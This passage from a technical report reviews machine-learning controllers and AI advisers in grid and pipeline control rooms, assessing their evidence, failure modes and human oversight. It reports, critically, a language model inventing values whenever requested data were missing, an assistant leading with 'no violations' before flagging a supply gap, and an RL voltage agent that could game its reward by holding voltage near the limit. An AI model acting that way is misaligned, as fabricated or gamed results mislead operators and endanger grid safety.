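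The limit was 59.5 hertz, which is also the usual American threshold for load shedding. The optimizer uses the wind turbines as little as possible while staying within the limit, and the network learned to do the same, so the frequency drops almost exactly to the limit. In the simplified model, small errors by the network sometimes took it slightly lower. Kamal and colleagues argue that a brief dip would not usually trigger load shedding, because the relays wait before they act. They add that designers can choose a more cautious limit, which would be wise given how close this one is to the threshold.

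*Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of instability, in which a battery's inverter and the grid disturb each other's currents. A reinforcement learning agent proposes how much active and reactive power the battery should supply, and a separate neural network predicts whether the inverter would be stable at that setting. If the network predicts instability, a search routine replaces the command with the nearest one that the network predicts would be stable.

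In simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.73 hertz without the battery, 0.40 with an unfiltered agent and 0.44 with the filter, so the filter increased the deviation only slightly. Liu and colleagues write that the filter guarantees stability with no violations, but the network that classifies commands as stable or unstable was right in 99.64 percent of validation cases, or wrong about once in 280. Some of these errors would only reject a safe command, but others would accept an unsafe one. The second kind matters more than the average error rate suggests, because the search moves each rejected command to the edge of the region that the network classifies as stable, where the network is probably least reliable. Requiring a higher confidence score from the network would leave more margin.

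Liu and colleagues tested part of their work on hardware. They connected a real inverter to a programmable power source that imitated the grid, and tried settings from before and after the filter's corrections. The currents oscillated and became distorted at the uncorrected settings but were steady at the corrected ones. This supports the filter's corrections at a few fixed settings, but the frequency results all come from simulation.

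Other recent work was tested only in software. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) reports simulations of a single inverter and of a standard test grid with two areas. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a controller on a signal that the American grid operator PJM sent to batteries in 2013. The controller reduced the deep charging cycles that wear batteries out. But a recorded signal stays the same whatever the batteries do, so this test could not show how they would affect the grid. Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine*, attribute the slow adoption of such controllers in safety-critical energy systems to problems with training, deployment and trust.

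### How Swissgrid's autopilot chooses reserves

Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot uses machine learning only to forecast how far Swiss generation and consumption will be out of balance. A conventional optimizer then chooses the cheapest mix from three kinds of reserves to correct the imbalance. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for the companies that trade on the Swiss grid, lists replacement reserves as the cheapest on average, followed by manually activated reserves and then automatically activated reserves.

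The cheaper reserves are slow, so Swissgrid has to order them before it fully knows the imbalance. The automatic reserves follow the actual imbalance and cover whatever is left. A better forecast therefore saves money by letting Swissgrid buy more of its balancing energy in advance.

The cheapest order can be larger than the grid turns out to need. Suppose the shortage over the next hour is equally likely to be 50 or 150 megawatts. Manual reserves cost 100 euros per megawatt-hour, and automatic reserves cost 200. If there is a surplus, power plants pay the operator 40 euros for each megawatt-hour they no longer have to produce.

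| Manual reserves ordered | Cost if 50 MW short | Cost if 150 MW short | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | €5,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| 150 MW | €11,000 | €15,000 | €13,000 |

The larger order is cheaper on average, although half the time the operator then has to reverse reserves it has paid for. Swissgrid calls these reversals counter-activations. A cautious person might avoid them because they look like mistakes, but an optimizer allows them whenever doing so lowers the expected cost.

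### From an adviser to an autopilot

The project grew out of several master's theses. Swissgrid started developing a prototype in November 2023 and introduced it in the control room in May 2024. The prototype recommended which reserves to activate, and operators decided whether to follow the recommendation.

Operators hardly used the tool. Swissgrid reports that they asked why a machine should suddenly be better at a task they had done for decades. The tool also took too much time on a busy shift. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help operate it, which increased its use until the company could automate the process.

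The teams then agreed to simply try automation. They began designing the autopilot in January 2025 and put a first version into operation in May. It now sends orders without waiting for approval. Operators monitor the grid, regularly check and categorize the results, and still make a small share of the activations themselves.

This history complicates the usual advice to start with a program that only makes recommendations. The advisory stage should have given operators a year to learn when they could trust the program, but they used it too little to learn this. Automation removed the extra work, but operators then began supervising the program with little experience of it.

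### The autopilot's results

In "Optimizer under Stress", their talk at the November 2025 partner meeting, Jennifer Abou-Najm and Jacob Tran of Swissgrid compared the autopilot with the system operators.

| Measure | System operators | Autopilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW | −37% |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million | −23% |
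| Replacement and manual reserves activated | 240 | 302 | +26% |
| Automatic reserves activated | 192 | 139 | −28% |
| Counter-activations | 51 | 56 | +10% |

The last three rows are totals in gigawatts, as the slides give them. According to Swissgrid, the autopilot made 96 percent of all activations.

Swissgrid reported these results itself, and the annual costs are projections because the autopilot had been operating for only six months. Savings also depend on prices. The average cost of automatic reserves that add power rose by about 109 euros per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, so each megawatt-hour the autopilot avoided saved more money. It is plausible that the autopilot reduces costs, since a program with a better forecast should need fewer expensive corrections, but the exact saving is less certain.

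An average error of 51 megawatts also doesn't show how large the error gets at the worst moments. The average Swiss imbalance was about 120 to 134 megawatts between January 2024 and June 2025, depending on the day of the week, but the highest 1 percent of values were above roughly 500 to 630 megawatts. Errors in solar power forecasts are one of the main causes of imbalance. The autopilot's error when the imbalance is largest matters more for the safety of the grid than its average error.

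### A new price rule

Much of the talk concerned a change in Swiss market rules due on January 1, 2026. Companies that buy and sell power in Switzerland belong to balance groups, each of which is supposed to match its supply to its consumption. The old prices discouraged every deviation from the plan. Under the new single price, a group with a surplus earns money when the country is short of power, so groups have a reason to deviate in the direction that reduces the national imbalance.

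The autopilot can order too much reserve power if balance groups react to the price after it makes its forecast. For example, if it forecasts a shortage of 100 megawatts and orders 100 megawatts of reserves, and balance groups then add 60 megawatts to earn the high price, the country has a surplus of 60 megawatts. The forecast may have been correct when the autopilot made it. Swissgrid also advised the groups to change their positions gradually to avoid oscillations.

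The autopilot's model needed two years of training data, all of which predated the new rules, so it could not predict how groups would react to them. Abou-Najm and Tran considered replacing it with a model trained on recent data, which they expected to do better on the few occasions when groups reacted strongly but worse the rest of the time. They proposed keeping the old model, adding a short-term one, and training a third program to combine the two forecasts.

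The combination may work, but it also has to learn from experience under the new rules, and it will have the fewest examples of the rare occasions that matter most. Swissgrid planned to support it with alarms, dashboards, joint training and a direct channel between operators and developers. These measures are probably more useful in the first months than the improved model, because a person who has read the new rules can anticipate how traders might respond before the response appears in any data.

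### The voltage agent in Jiangsu

Operators can control voltage by adjusting generators, switching reactors and changing transformer settings. Much of this follows instructions that engineers worked out in advance for a few severe cases. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called Grid Mind to choose adjustments for the current situation. State Grid funded the work, and the researchers thank two employees of its Jiangsu company for their ideas.

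Grid Mind receives the voltages at the buses and the power flows on the lines, and chooses a voltage setting for each generator. Its reward is positive if every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 times normal, negative if any is outside that range, and very negative if the power-flow calculation fails. The program divides the total reward by the number of attempts, so Grid Mind learns to solve the problem in one attempt.

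On a simulated grid with 14 buses, the agent learned from 10,000 random cases and then solved most new ones in one or two steps. But the task was narrow. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a presentation of the same project, reports that the agent had only 120 possible actions. Each action assigned five different settings to five generators, one to each, so the agent could never give two generators the same setting or leave all five at normal. The presentation also reports that performance declined when the agent had more actions to choose from.

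In one test by Diao and colleagues, the agent's score suddenly dropped around case 4,100 because it had tried a random action. Reinforcement learning needs such experiments, but on a live grid they could push voltages out of range. As a safeguard in the original design, an operator would check each action before carrying it out. Shi and Wang expected the agent to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of automatic grid operation in the long term.

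*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in the control center of State Grid's Jiangsu company. The prototype exchanged data with the center's main control software every five minutes and computed its actions in less than 20 milliseconds. It was designed to keep voltages within limits and reduce energy losses without overloading any line. Evidence that it worked came from numerical studies of real snapshots of the grid. These studies are a harder test than random cases on 14 buses, but they don't show what happened to the voltages after operators or equipment carried out the actions.

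It is also unclear whether the prototype led to routine use. Di Shi, who helped develop Grid Mind, was the lead author of a 2024 study that calls the practical deployment of such agents "nascent". Since Shi knew the Chinese project well, this suggests that learned agents were not yet commonly used for automatic voltage control, though the Jiangsu center may have kept using its own.

The agent's speed matters less than it may seem to, because a five-minute cycle leaves enough time after the 20-millisecond computation for a conventional power-flow calculation to check the action and for an operator to read the result. The cycle is also too slow for some emergencies. In Spain in 2025, 78 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the point of no return, so an agent that ran every five minutes would have had about a one in four chance of running in that time.

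### Tests on a model of New England

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several agents on problems that worry real operators. They worked with staff of ISO New England, which runs the grid in six American states. They used the 14-bus grid, an artificial 200-bus grid of Illinois, and the operator's own detailed model of New England. They reduced the New England model from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 by merging buses separated only by circuit breakers.

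The grid model used in training may be inaccurate. Shi and colleagues trained agents on versions of the two smaller grids with wrong impedance values for the lines, then tested them on the correct versions. The errors ranged from 8 percent on a single line to as much as 20 percent on every line. The agents still corrected most voltage problems in one step, but the errors made them somewhat less efficient when their reward also covered energy losses.

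An agent that reads actual voltages can tolerate such errors because the measurements show where the problem is, even if each adjustment has a slightly different effect from the one it learned. The study did not test the agent with wrong measurements or with a failed line that the control software still listed as in service, both of which would be harder.

Line failures are another worry because they change the grid. On the Illinois grid, the researchers randomly disconnected one of the ten most heavily loaded lines. On the New England model, they used 20 selected failures of one or two lines. The agents handled these failures, but they had also trained on them. Shi and colleagues then tested 10 new failures on the New England model in 5,000 situations, and the agent corrected the voltages in a single step every time.

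This is the best evidence that such an agent can handle unfamiliar conditions, but it covers few of the possible failures. The reduced model has about 3,400 lines and transformers, which gives almost 5.8 million possible pairs. Even if the 10 failures had been a random sample, 10 successes would be consistent with an agent that mishandles up to a quarter of all possible failures. The 5,000 situations add little evidence about other failures, because they vary the load and generation around the same 10.

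All the study's tests were simulations, although its title refers to real-world power systems. The tests compared steady conditions before and after each action, so they could not show whether voltages briefly rose high enough in between to trip a power plant. Laboratory tests can capture some of what simulations miss. Sandia, an American national laboratory, has connected its own learned voltage controls to commercial inverters while simulating rapid changes in the grid. Sandia researcher Darbali-Zamora noted that computer simulations can miss communication problems.

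Shi and colleagues also found that an agent may make far more adjustments than necessary. In one test, an agent controlling 17 transformers adjusted all of them in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. Each adjustment wears the equipment. When the researchers added a reward for leaving transformers alone, the agent made fewer adjustments and still controlled the voltage.

Grid Mind's original reward gives 1.05 times normal voltage the same score as normal voltage. If customers draw the same power at the higher voltage, the current is lower, and line losses, which vary with the square of the current, fall by about 9 percent. An agent that is also rewarded for lower losses can therefore increase its reward by keeping the voltage near its upper limit, where the grid has the least room for a further rise. Designers can prevent this by giving higher rewards for voltages closer to normal.

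### What happens when each controller is wrong

| Controller | Time for a person to correct it | Likely result of an error | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned frequency control | None during a disturbance | Oscillations or load shedding within seconds | The restricted shape of its response, limits on each device, and load shedding |
| Swissgrid's autopilot | Minutes | Higher costs and greater use of automatic reserves | Automatic reserves and power from neighboring countries |
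| Voltage agent with operator approval | Up to about five minutes | Voltages outside their limits if the operator misses the error | The operator's check and protection relays |
| Voltage agent without approval | Little or none before the action takes effect | Voltages outside their limits, and possibly disconnected plants | Protection relays, which can themselves make a voltage problem worse |

Swissgrid could automate balancing with relatively little risk because a conventional controller still corrects the autopilot's errors. If the autopilot orders 200 megawatts of extra power when the country already has a surplus of 100, the automatic reserves have to remove 300 megawatts. Until they do, the excess flows to neighboring countries, and the frequency of the large European grid hardly changes. A large error would be more serious on a day when the automatic reserves are already in heavy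 use, because the protection ends when they run out.

The autopilot loosens coupling because it uses fewer automatic reserves in normal operation, leaving more to absorb surprises. Operators can also spot its errors easily by comparing its forecast with the actual imbalance a few minutes later, which Perrow would call direct information, or something close to it. But the new price rule adds a feedback loop, because balance groups respond to the same imbalance that the autopilot is correcting.

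Cui and colleagues' controller has several of Perrow's linear features. It has one purpose, depends on one local measurement, and follows a curve that an engineer can print and inspect, so it is hardly more complex than the straight-line rule it would replace. Liu and colleagues' design is more complex because one neural network checks another's commands and both depend on the same voltage measurement. A faulty meter could cause errors in both, so the meter would be a common-mode connection between the controller and its safeguard.

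A voltage agent adjusts several generators together, so its errors can affect a wide area. On Perrow's list this counts as interconnected subsystems. The agent could still simplify the control room's work if it replaced a series of separate manual adjustments. The operator who approves its actions is a weaker safeguard if both rely on the same control software, just as a safety check is weaker if it shares a list of lines with a topology agent. Comparing the agent's data with measurements that reach the control room by a separate route would help catch faulty data before anyone acts on it.

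## AI advisers and alarm tools in control rooms

Some AI tools in control rooms only sort requests, explain alarms or set up calculations, and leave every decision to the operators. The California grid operator had put one into operation by 2026. GridMind and eGridGPT, both from US national laboratories, are demonstrations. A wrong answer from such a tool can still lead an operator to open a breaker or change a plant's output, or to do nothing when action is needed.

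### Outage requests in California

Before an owner takes a power plant or line out of service for repairs, someone has to check that the grid can do without it. The California Independent System Operator does this for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Together, its analysts spend about 40 hours a day reviewing them, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

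Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) announced the pilot of Genie, a tool from OATI, in July 2025. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI. Every night Genie analyzes more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model, estimates its effects on the market, compares it with past outages and searches the request's text for keywords. Reviewers start the day with a report that flags unusual requests. They can also question a chatbot that cites the operating procedures it used, and check a map of spare generating capacity in each area.

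Khuhro reports these speeds but no error rate. When asked how to detect events that a model misses, the panel he describes recommended comparing the model with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defense. That defense depends on reviewers reading the requests that Genie did not flag. Suppose 10 of each night's 500 requests would cause a serious conflict, and the tool flags 9 of them and nothing else. It classifies 99.8 percent of requests correctly but misses one serious conflict every night. Conventional contingency analysis would probably catch many of these conflicts before the equipment went out of service.

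### GridMind

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype of the same name from Argonne National Laboratory, unrelated to the Chinese voltage agent Grid Mind. The user types a request, such as raising the load at one bus of a test grid. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, identifies the calculation needed and passes it to a conventional analysis program, which solves the optimal power flow or simulates the loss of each line. GridMind then shows costs, voltages and line loads with an explanation in plain language.

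Jin and colleagues tested six language models on a 118-bus grid, and all six solved the dispatch problem. They then prompted each model to list the five most critical lines. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137 percent, while the sixth had one different line and reported 165 percent. All six used the same analysis program, so the difference came from the calculations the sixth model ran or how it interpreted the results. Jin and colleagues suggest that the sixth may have identified stresses the others missed. They had no reference answer, although simulating every outage with conventional software could at least have settled the overload figure.

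One sample answer in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* lists 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868.4 megawatts of generation, a gap of 9 percent. The system first reports that the calculation succeeded and violated no limits, and only further down does it flag the gap as a likely reporting error. *GridMind* says that trusted tools produce all the numbers and that the system verifies them before users see them. The system was right to flag the gap, but a busy operator might have stopped reading at "no violations". The paper's six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

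### eGridGPT and its alarm tool

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, began eGridGPT as an assistant for emergencies. In the design that Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe in *eGridGPT*, a language model receives the operator's question together with SCADA measurements and results from the state estimator and contingency analysis. It proposes responses, which are tested in a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communications link. The operator sees only the proposals that pass, then makes the decision. Choi and colleagues report only one result, for the separate task of matching equipment names between two models of the same grid, which eGridGPT did in minutes instead of weeks. That result is useful, but it doesn't test eGridGPT's advice in an emergency.

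*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents the project's alarm tool, SEA-IT, for control rooms that may receive 1,000 alarms an hour. The tool combines alarm records with operating instructions and shows locations, priorities and the time available for action. In Kroposki's example, SEA-IT first reports that many lines are down and no measurements are arriving, and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to repeat the power-flow calculation and adjust generation. Finally, it warns of a possible energy emergency and displays the relevant procedure.

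Choi (2026) reports in *Control Room of the Future* that by June 2026 SEA-IT was running on a model installed on site but was still a research system. Choi lists extreme cases absent from an AI's training data among the main obstacles to using AI in control rooms.

### Error rates in related tools

The most detailed figures come from *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), which tested an AI research assistant on a model of the Greek grid. The assistant completed 93.7 percent of its tasks. A separate program limited what the language model could do and filled in every number from the analysis software's results. Without that program, the software's results supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of answers. In all 30 runs where the requested data were missing, the model invented values.

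With the program in place, about a third of the failures came from the language model choosing the wrong analysis or giving it the wrong inputs. An operator can therefore get a correct number that belongs to a different question from the one they asked. The models tested were fairly small ones that a utility could run on its own computers, so larger models might choose better.

General chatbots did worse when the research institute EPRI tested them on more than 2,100 questions about the power industry. Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs* reports that accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50 percent. Letting a model search for information can help, but according to the EPRI Journal, higher average accuracy may hide errors caused by misleading sources.

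EPRI also has an alarm assistant, aLLarMa, which anyone can try on a public website. EPRI (2026) says the tool's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" because they separate the language model from the operational data. This may prevent invented alarms, but the model could still search for the wrong ones. In *aLLarMa*, Shah, Kelly and Tang published the raw logs of their evaluation, so outsiders can check the tool's answers.

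### A wrong summary of an alarm flood

EPRI's *Control Room of the Future Stage 3 Final Report* describes a prototype alarm tool for the Australian market operator, which collected 8.8 million alarm records in two months, or about 6,000 an hour. Most were routine notices that filters hide from control-room staff. The prototype links new alarms to similar past incidents, but the market operator had not yet put it into real-time use. Some major incidents in the data caused no large spike in alarms, so a tool that looks only for spikes would miss them.

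If a storm set off 400 alarms in a few minutes, an operator who needed three seconds for each would take 20 minutes to read them. A tool that groups the alarms correctly might instead show a single message, such as "Substation X has lost two lines, and a neighboring line is overloaded." The operator can then start to reduce the overload within a minute. In Perrow's terms, the tool has reduced complexity by making the connections between failures visible.

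Suppose the storm has also cut the data link to substation X. The control room gets no alarms about the two open lines there because it receives no data from X. The tool attributes the whole flood of alarms to the broken link and advises the operator to restart it. The overload alarm from the neighboring substation is correct, but the tool lists it under "unreliable readings". The operator waits for the link to come back while the overloaded line heats up and sags.

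Other measurements could reveal the mistake:

| Measurement | Only the data link has failed | Two lines have also opened |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from substation X | Missing | Missing |
| Flow at the far ends of the two lines | About the same as before | Close to zero |
| Flow on neighboring lines | About the same as before | Higher |

A simple program could make this comparison without a language model. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) supports this approach using simulated alarm floods on telephone networks. In 12 cases, a site lost power and raised no alarm. The language models identified none of these cases. Of two methods that traced the connections between devices, one found all 12 and the other found 10. Grid alarms differ from telephone alarms, but missing data from a dead substation poses the same difficulty.

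A tool that summarizes alarms adds complexity by putting another layer of indirect information between the operator and the grid. A meter measures the current, SCADA transmits the reading, a rule turns it into an alarm, and the tool turns many alarms into a sentence. An error at any step can reach the operator. In Ohio in 2003, the frozen alarm screen made the grid appear normal. A wrong summary instead offers an explanation for the alarms, which gives the operator a reason to stop looking. A safer display would keep the original alarms one click away and put those that do not fit the summary at the top.

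### How operators kept the lights on

High-reliability researchers have studied the skills operators would need to catch such an error. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini belonged to a Berkeley group that studied the electric utility PG&E, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Their paper *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) describes organizations that follow rank and written procedure in quiet periods. When the work speeds up, authority moves to the people with the most relevant skill, whatever their rank, and colleagues watch one another's work for signs of overload.

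Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which now uses Genie, during and after the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. In *High Reliability Management* (2008), they explain that operators worked in four ways, depending on how unpredictable conditions were and how many options they had.

| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
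| **Stable conditions** | "Just in case": rely on ample reserves | "Just this way": impose one solution, such as ordering consumers to cut back |
| **Unpredictable conditions** | "Just in time": keep combining resources in new ways | "Just for now": patch the immediate problem, though the patch may cause another |

The last of these was the most dangerous, and good operators tried to get out of it quickly. They recognized patterns across the whole grid and worked out what those patterns meant for the case at hand. They also phoned power plants and neighboring control rooms to find options that their screens didn't show. Roe and Schulman credit this work with keeping the grid running when the market's design made that harder. Their account is evidence against Perrow's pessimism, though a few years in one control room provide little evidence about very rare accidents.

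An alarm tool could take over some of the pattern recognition and leave operators more time for telephone calls, but it could also stop them from practicing that skill. Reviewing outage requests by hand is tedious, but it probably teaches analysts which combinations of outages cause trouble, and they may need that knowledge when Genie's report is wrong. An alarm summary is also a simplification, and Kroposki lists "reluctance to simplify" among the traits of a highly reliable utility.

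Experiments in other fields suggest that reliance on such tools is a serious risk. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a mostly reliable computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to alert students to an event, they missed it more often than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when correct instruments contradicted it.

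Skills can also fade when people work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI, the share of colonoscopies done without it in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Grid operators also do different work, so the result may not apply to them.

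Operators may also rely on a tool too little, as Swissgrid's did before the company turned its advisory tool into an autopilot. Regular drills with the tool switched off, or with a deliberately wrong summary, would show a utility whether its operators rely on the tool too much or too little.

### Central control and local judgment

Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central control but complexity calls for local judgment. This dilemma is partly about training, since he doubted that an organization could train the same people both to carry out a planned response without debate and to depart from it when a failure is unexpected.

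La Porte and Consolini argue that organizations can switch between centralized and decentralized decision-making as conditions change. This works if people notice the change in time. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators failed to notice for an hour.

An adviser could ease the dilemma by showing local staff the whole grid and quickly informing the control room of local conditions. But if neighboring control rooms use the same model and data, their operators may all accept the same wrong explanation. In 2003, AEP's separate readings gave FirstEnergy a chance to discover its mistake, though FirstEnergy did not take it. SEA-IT's yes-or-no questions are quick to answer in an emergency, but they steer the operator toward one proposed action. A tool that showed two possible causes and the measurement that would distinguish them would leave more room for local judgment.

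### New York's audit and missing records

After an accident, investigators need to know what an AI adviser showed the operator. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is only one person's judgment, but regulators have similar concerns.

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began auditing AI use by electric, gas and water utilities, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so the audit covers AI advisers. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* adds that the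 commission will compare the policies with common standards for managing AI. The commission is worried about invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early.

The commission will learn from an inventory where utilities use AI, but not whether they could reconstruct a particular answer. To do that, a utility would have to save the data the tool received, the version of the model, each calculation it requested, the text on the screen and the operator's response. Mylonas and colleagues kept a complete record for all 590 runs of their main test, so this is technically feasible. It is harder to explain why a model produced one summary rather than another, because the reasons it gives may not match the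 computation that produced the answer. Even so, investigators could use a good record to determine whether an operator ignored a correct warning or followed a wrong one.

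## Pipeline operations and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Operators in a pipeline control room set the pumps or compressors, open and close valves, decide what enters the pipe and in what order, and stop the line if the readings suggest a leak. They usually have more time to respond than grid operators, because gas lines hold a reserve of pressurized gas (linepack) and oil lines can be stopped. The exceptions are pressure surges on oil lines and faults in the low-pressure networks that bring gas to houses, where the wrong pressure can start fires within minutes.

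Researchers are applying learned models to some of these tasks. The best-documented failures (Bellingham in 1999, the Merrimack Valley in 2018 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021) involved older technology, but a learned controller would rely on the same kinds of sensors, computers and staff.

### What the control room decides

| Decision | Main inputs | Output | Time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
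| Pumps on an oil line | Pressures, flows, power prices | Which pumps run, and how fast | Minutes, or less during a surge |
| Compressors on a gas line | Pressures, expected deliveries, linepack | The pressure leaving each station | Minutes to hours |
| Valves | Pressures, flows, delivery orders | Which paths are open | Seconds on an oil line, often longer on a gas line |
| Batch order | Customers' orders, tank levels | The sequence, size and timing of batches | Days before a batch enters the pipe, very little afterwards |
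| Suspected leak | Flows in and out, pressure changes, calls from the field | Keep running, or stop and close valves | Minutes |

A company might want a better controller because pump settings affect how much energy a pipeline uses. On a level line, the pressure lost to friction grows roughly with the square of the flow. Pumping power is pressure times flow, so it grows roughly with the cube. A line could run at a steady flow of 1 for 24 hours, or at 1.2 for twelve hours at night and 0.8 for twelve hours during the day. Both plans deliver the same volume, but the uneven one needs 12 × (1.2³ + 0.8³) = 26.9 units of energy instead of 24.

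The uneven plan is still cheaper if night power costs less than about two-thirds as much as day power. At $45 per megawatt-hour by night and $90 by day, it saves 8 percent. A controller that minimizes cost would therefore choose it, whether engineers wrote the control rule or a training program found it. But the faster night flow makes the surge 20 percent larger if a valve closes suddenly. This reduces the margin that protects the pipe, and a reward that counts only cost would not reflect that reduction.

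### A learned model for gas compressors

Gas operators have to keep the pressure above a minimum at every delivery point. Running the compressors less saves energy but draws down the linepack, the gas stored in the pipes, so a setting that looks fine at noon can cause low pressure in the evening. Operators usually check a schedule by simulating the pressures across the network for the whole day.

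In *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation*, Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) replaced that simulation with a learned prediction. Their model takes a compressor schedule and outputs the pressure margin, the smallest gap between the predicted pressure and the permitted minimum. They describe each schedule with a few numbers to keep the search small, using either one setting for each block of hours or a sum of smooth waves. An optimizer then looks for a good schedule that satisfies the pressure limit.

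The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for its uncertainty. In the simplest version, the optimizer accepts a schedule only if:

μ − z × σ ≥ 0

For a 5 percent risk of low pressure, z is 1.645. A schedule with a predicted margin of 1 bar passes if σ is 0.5 bar, because 1 − 1.645 × 0.5 is positive, but fails if σ is 0.7 bar. Adebiyi and colleagues first transform the margin so that it fits a bell curve better, but the test is still a single inequality.

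An optimizer tends to pick schedules for which the model overestimates the safety margin. If 100 schedules have the same true margin and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, the schedule that looks safest will on average look about 1.25 bar safer than it is. This can happen even if the model is accurate on randomly chosen schedules.

Adebiyi and colleagues therefore checked the model at the schedules the optimizer had chosen and added those results to its data. Adding a result took about a ten-thousandth of the time needed to refit the model. For steady flow, the added results brought the risk of low pressure back within every tolerance they studied. When flows changed during the day, the model still underestimated the risk in some hours. A further correction based on observed errors brought the hourly violation rates closer to the stated tolerances, with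 little extra compressor work.

These are computational results, and "closer" leaves some excess risk. The tolerance also matters, because a 5 percent risk in every hour allows an average of 1.2 hours of low pressure a day, while 0.1 percent allows about nine hours a year. Engineers can at least see and argue about this number, which is harder with a reinforcement learning agent whose caution depends on the size of a penalty in its reward.

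*Natural-gas storage modelling by deep reinforcement learning* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to the gas market, using a simulator in which an agent acts as a storage operator. The agent observes the season, supply, demand, gas in storage and market shocks, then sets a price. Storage covers any difference between supply and demand at that price. The agent controls no compressors, but using such a pricing rule in a real market would change the flows that compressor operators have to handle.

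### Batch order

Fuel pipelines carry different products one after another in the same pipe. Neighboring batches mix where they meet, so schedulers try to put similar products side by side. They also need each batch to reach its terminal when the tank there has room. Ten batches can follow one another in 10! (about 3.6 million) orders.

A learned scheduler would use orders, tank levels and available pumps to propose a sequence of batches, with times and volumes. This is a fairly safe use of learned software, because staff have days to check a proposal before acting on it. Once the batches are in the pipe, nobody can rearrange them. The US Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021) gives their speed as about five miles an hour, so a batch takes more than 12 days to travel 1,500 miles. Perrow lists an invariant sequence as a feature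 of tight coupling, and a fuel line has one even though the whole sequence can stop and wait.

Companies can also make scheduling easier by carrying fewer kinds of fuel. S&P Global reports that in March 2025 Colonial proposed to stop carrying overlapping grades of gasoline that differ in how readily they evaporate. The company expected to gain up to 10,000 barrels a day of capacity, or 0.4 percent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the proposal in November 2025 but left Colonial free to try again. Fewer grades would give operators fewer combinations to track. A learned scheduler might instead let the company carry more grades than its staff could manage if the software failed.

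### Why most leak alarms are false

The simplest leak detector compares what enters a line with what leaves it, after allowing for changes in the amount inside. Meters are never exact, so the detector has to ignore small differences. With a threshold of 0.5 percent on a line that carries a million barrels a day, it can miss a leak of almost 5,000 barrels a day.

People on the ground are therefore still needed to confirm leaks. In August 2020, a Colonial employee confirmed gasoline at the surface near one of the company's lines in North Carolina at 18:42, according to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. The control center began shutting down the lines a minute later. The company first estimated the release at 75 barrels, which later proved far too low.

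Other detectors look for the pressure drop that travels along the pipe from a new leak. If sensors stand at both ends of a section of length *L*, and the wave travels at speed *a* and arrives at the downstream end Δt seconds later than at the upstream end, the leak's distance from the upstream end is:

x = (L − a × Δt) / 2

On a 40-kilometer section with a wave speed of 1 kilometer per second, a leak is 15 kilometers from the upstream end if its pressure wave reaches that end 10 seconds before it reaches the downstream end. If the clocks at the two ends differ by 2 seconds, the estimate is off by 1 kilometer.

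A learned leak detector can combine flows, pressures, temperatures, pump starts and valve positions to estimate the probability that the line is leaking, and sometimes the leak's location and size. A company has plenty of data from normal operation but very few real leaks to train on, so it has to add simulated leaks or withdraw product from the line to imitate them.

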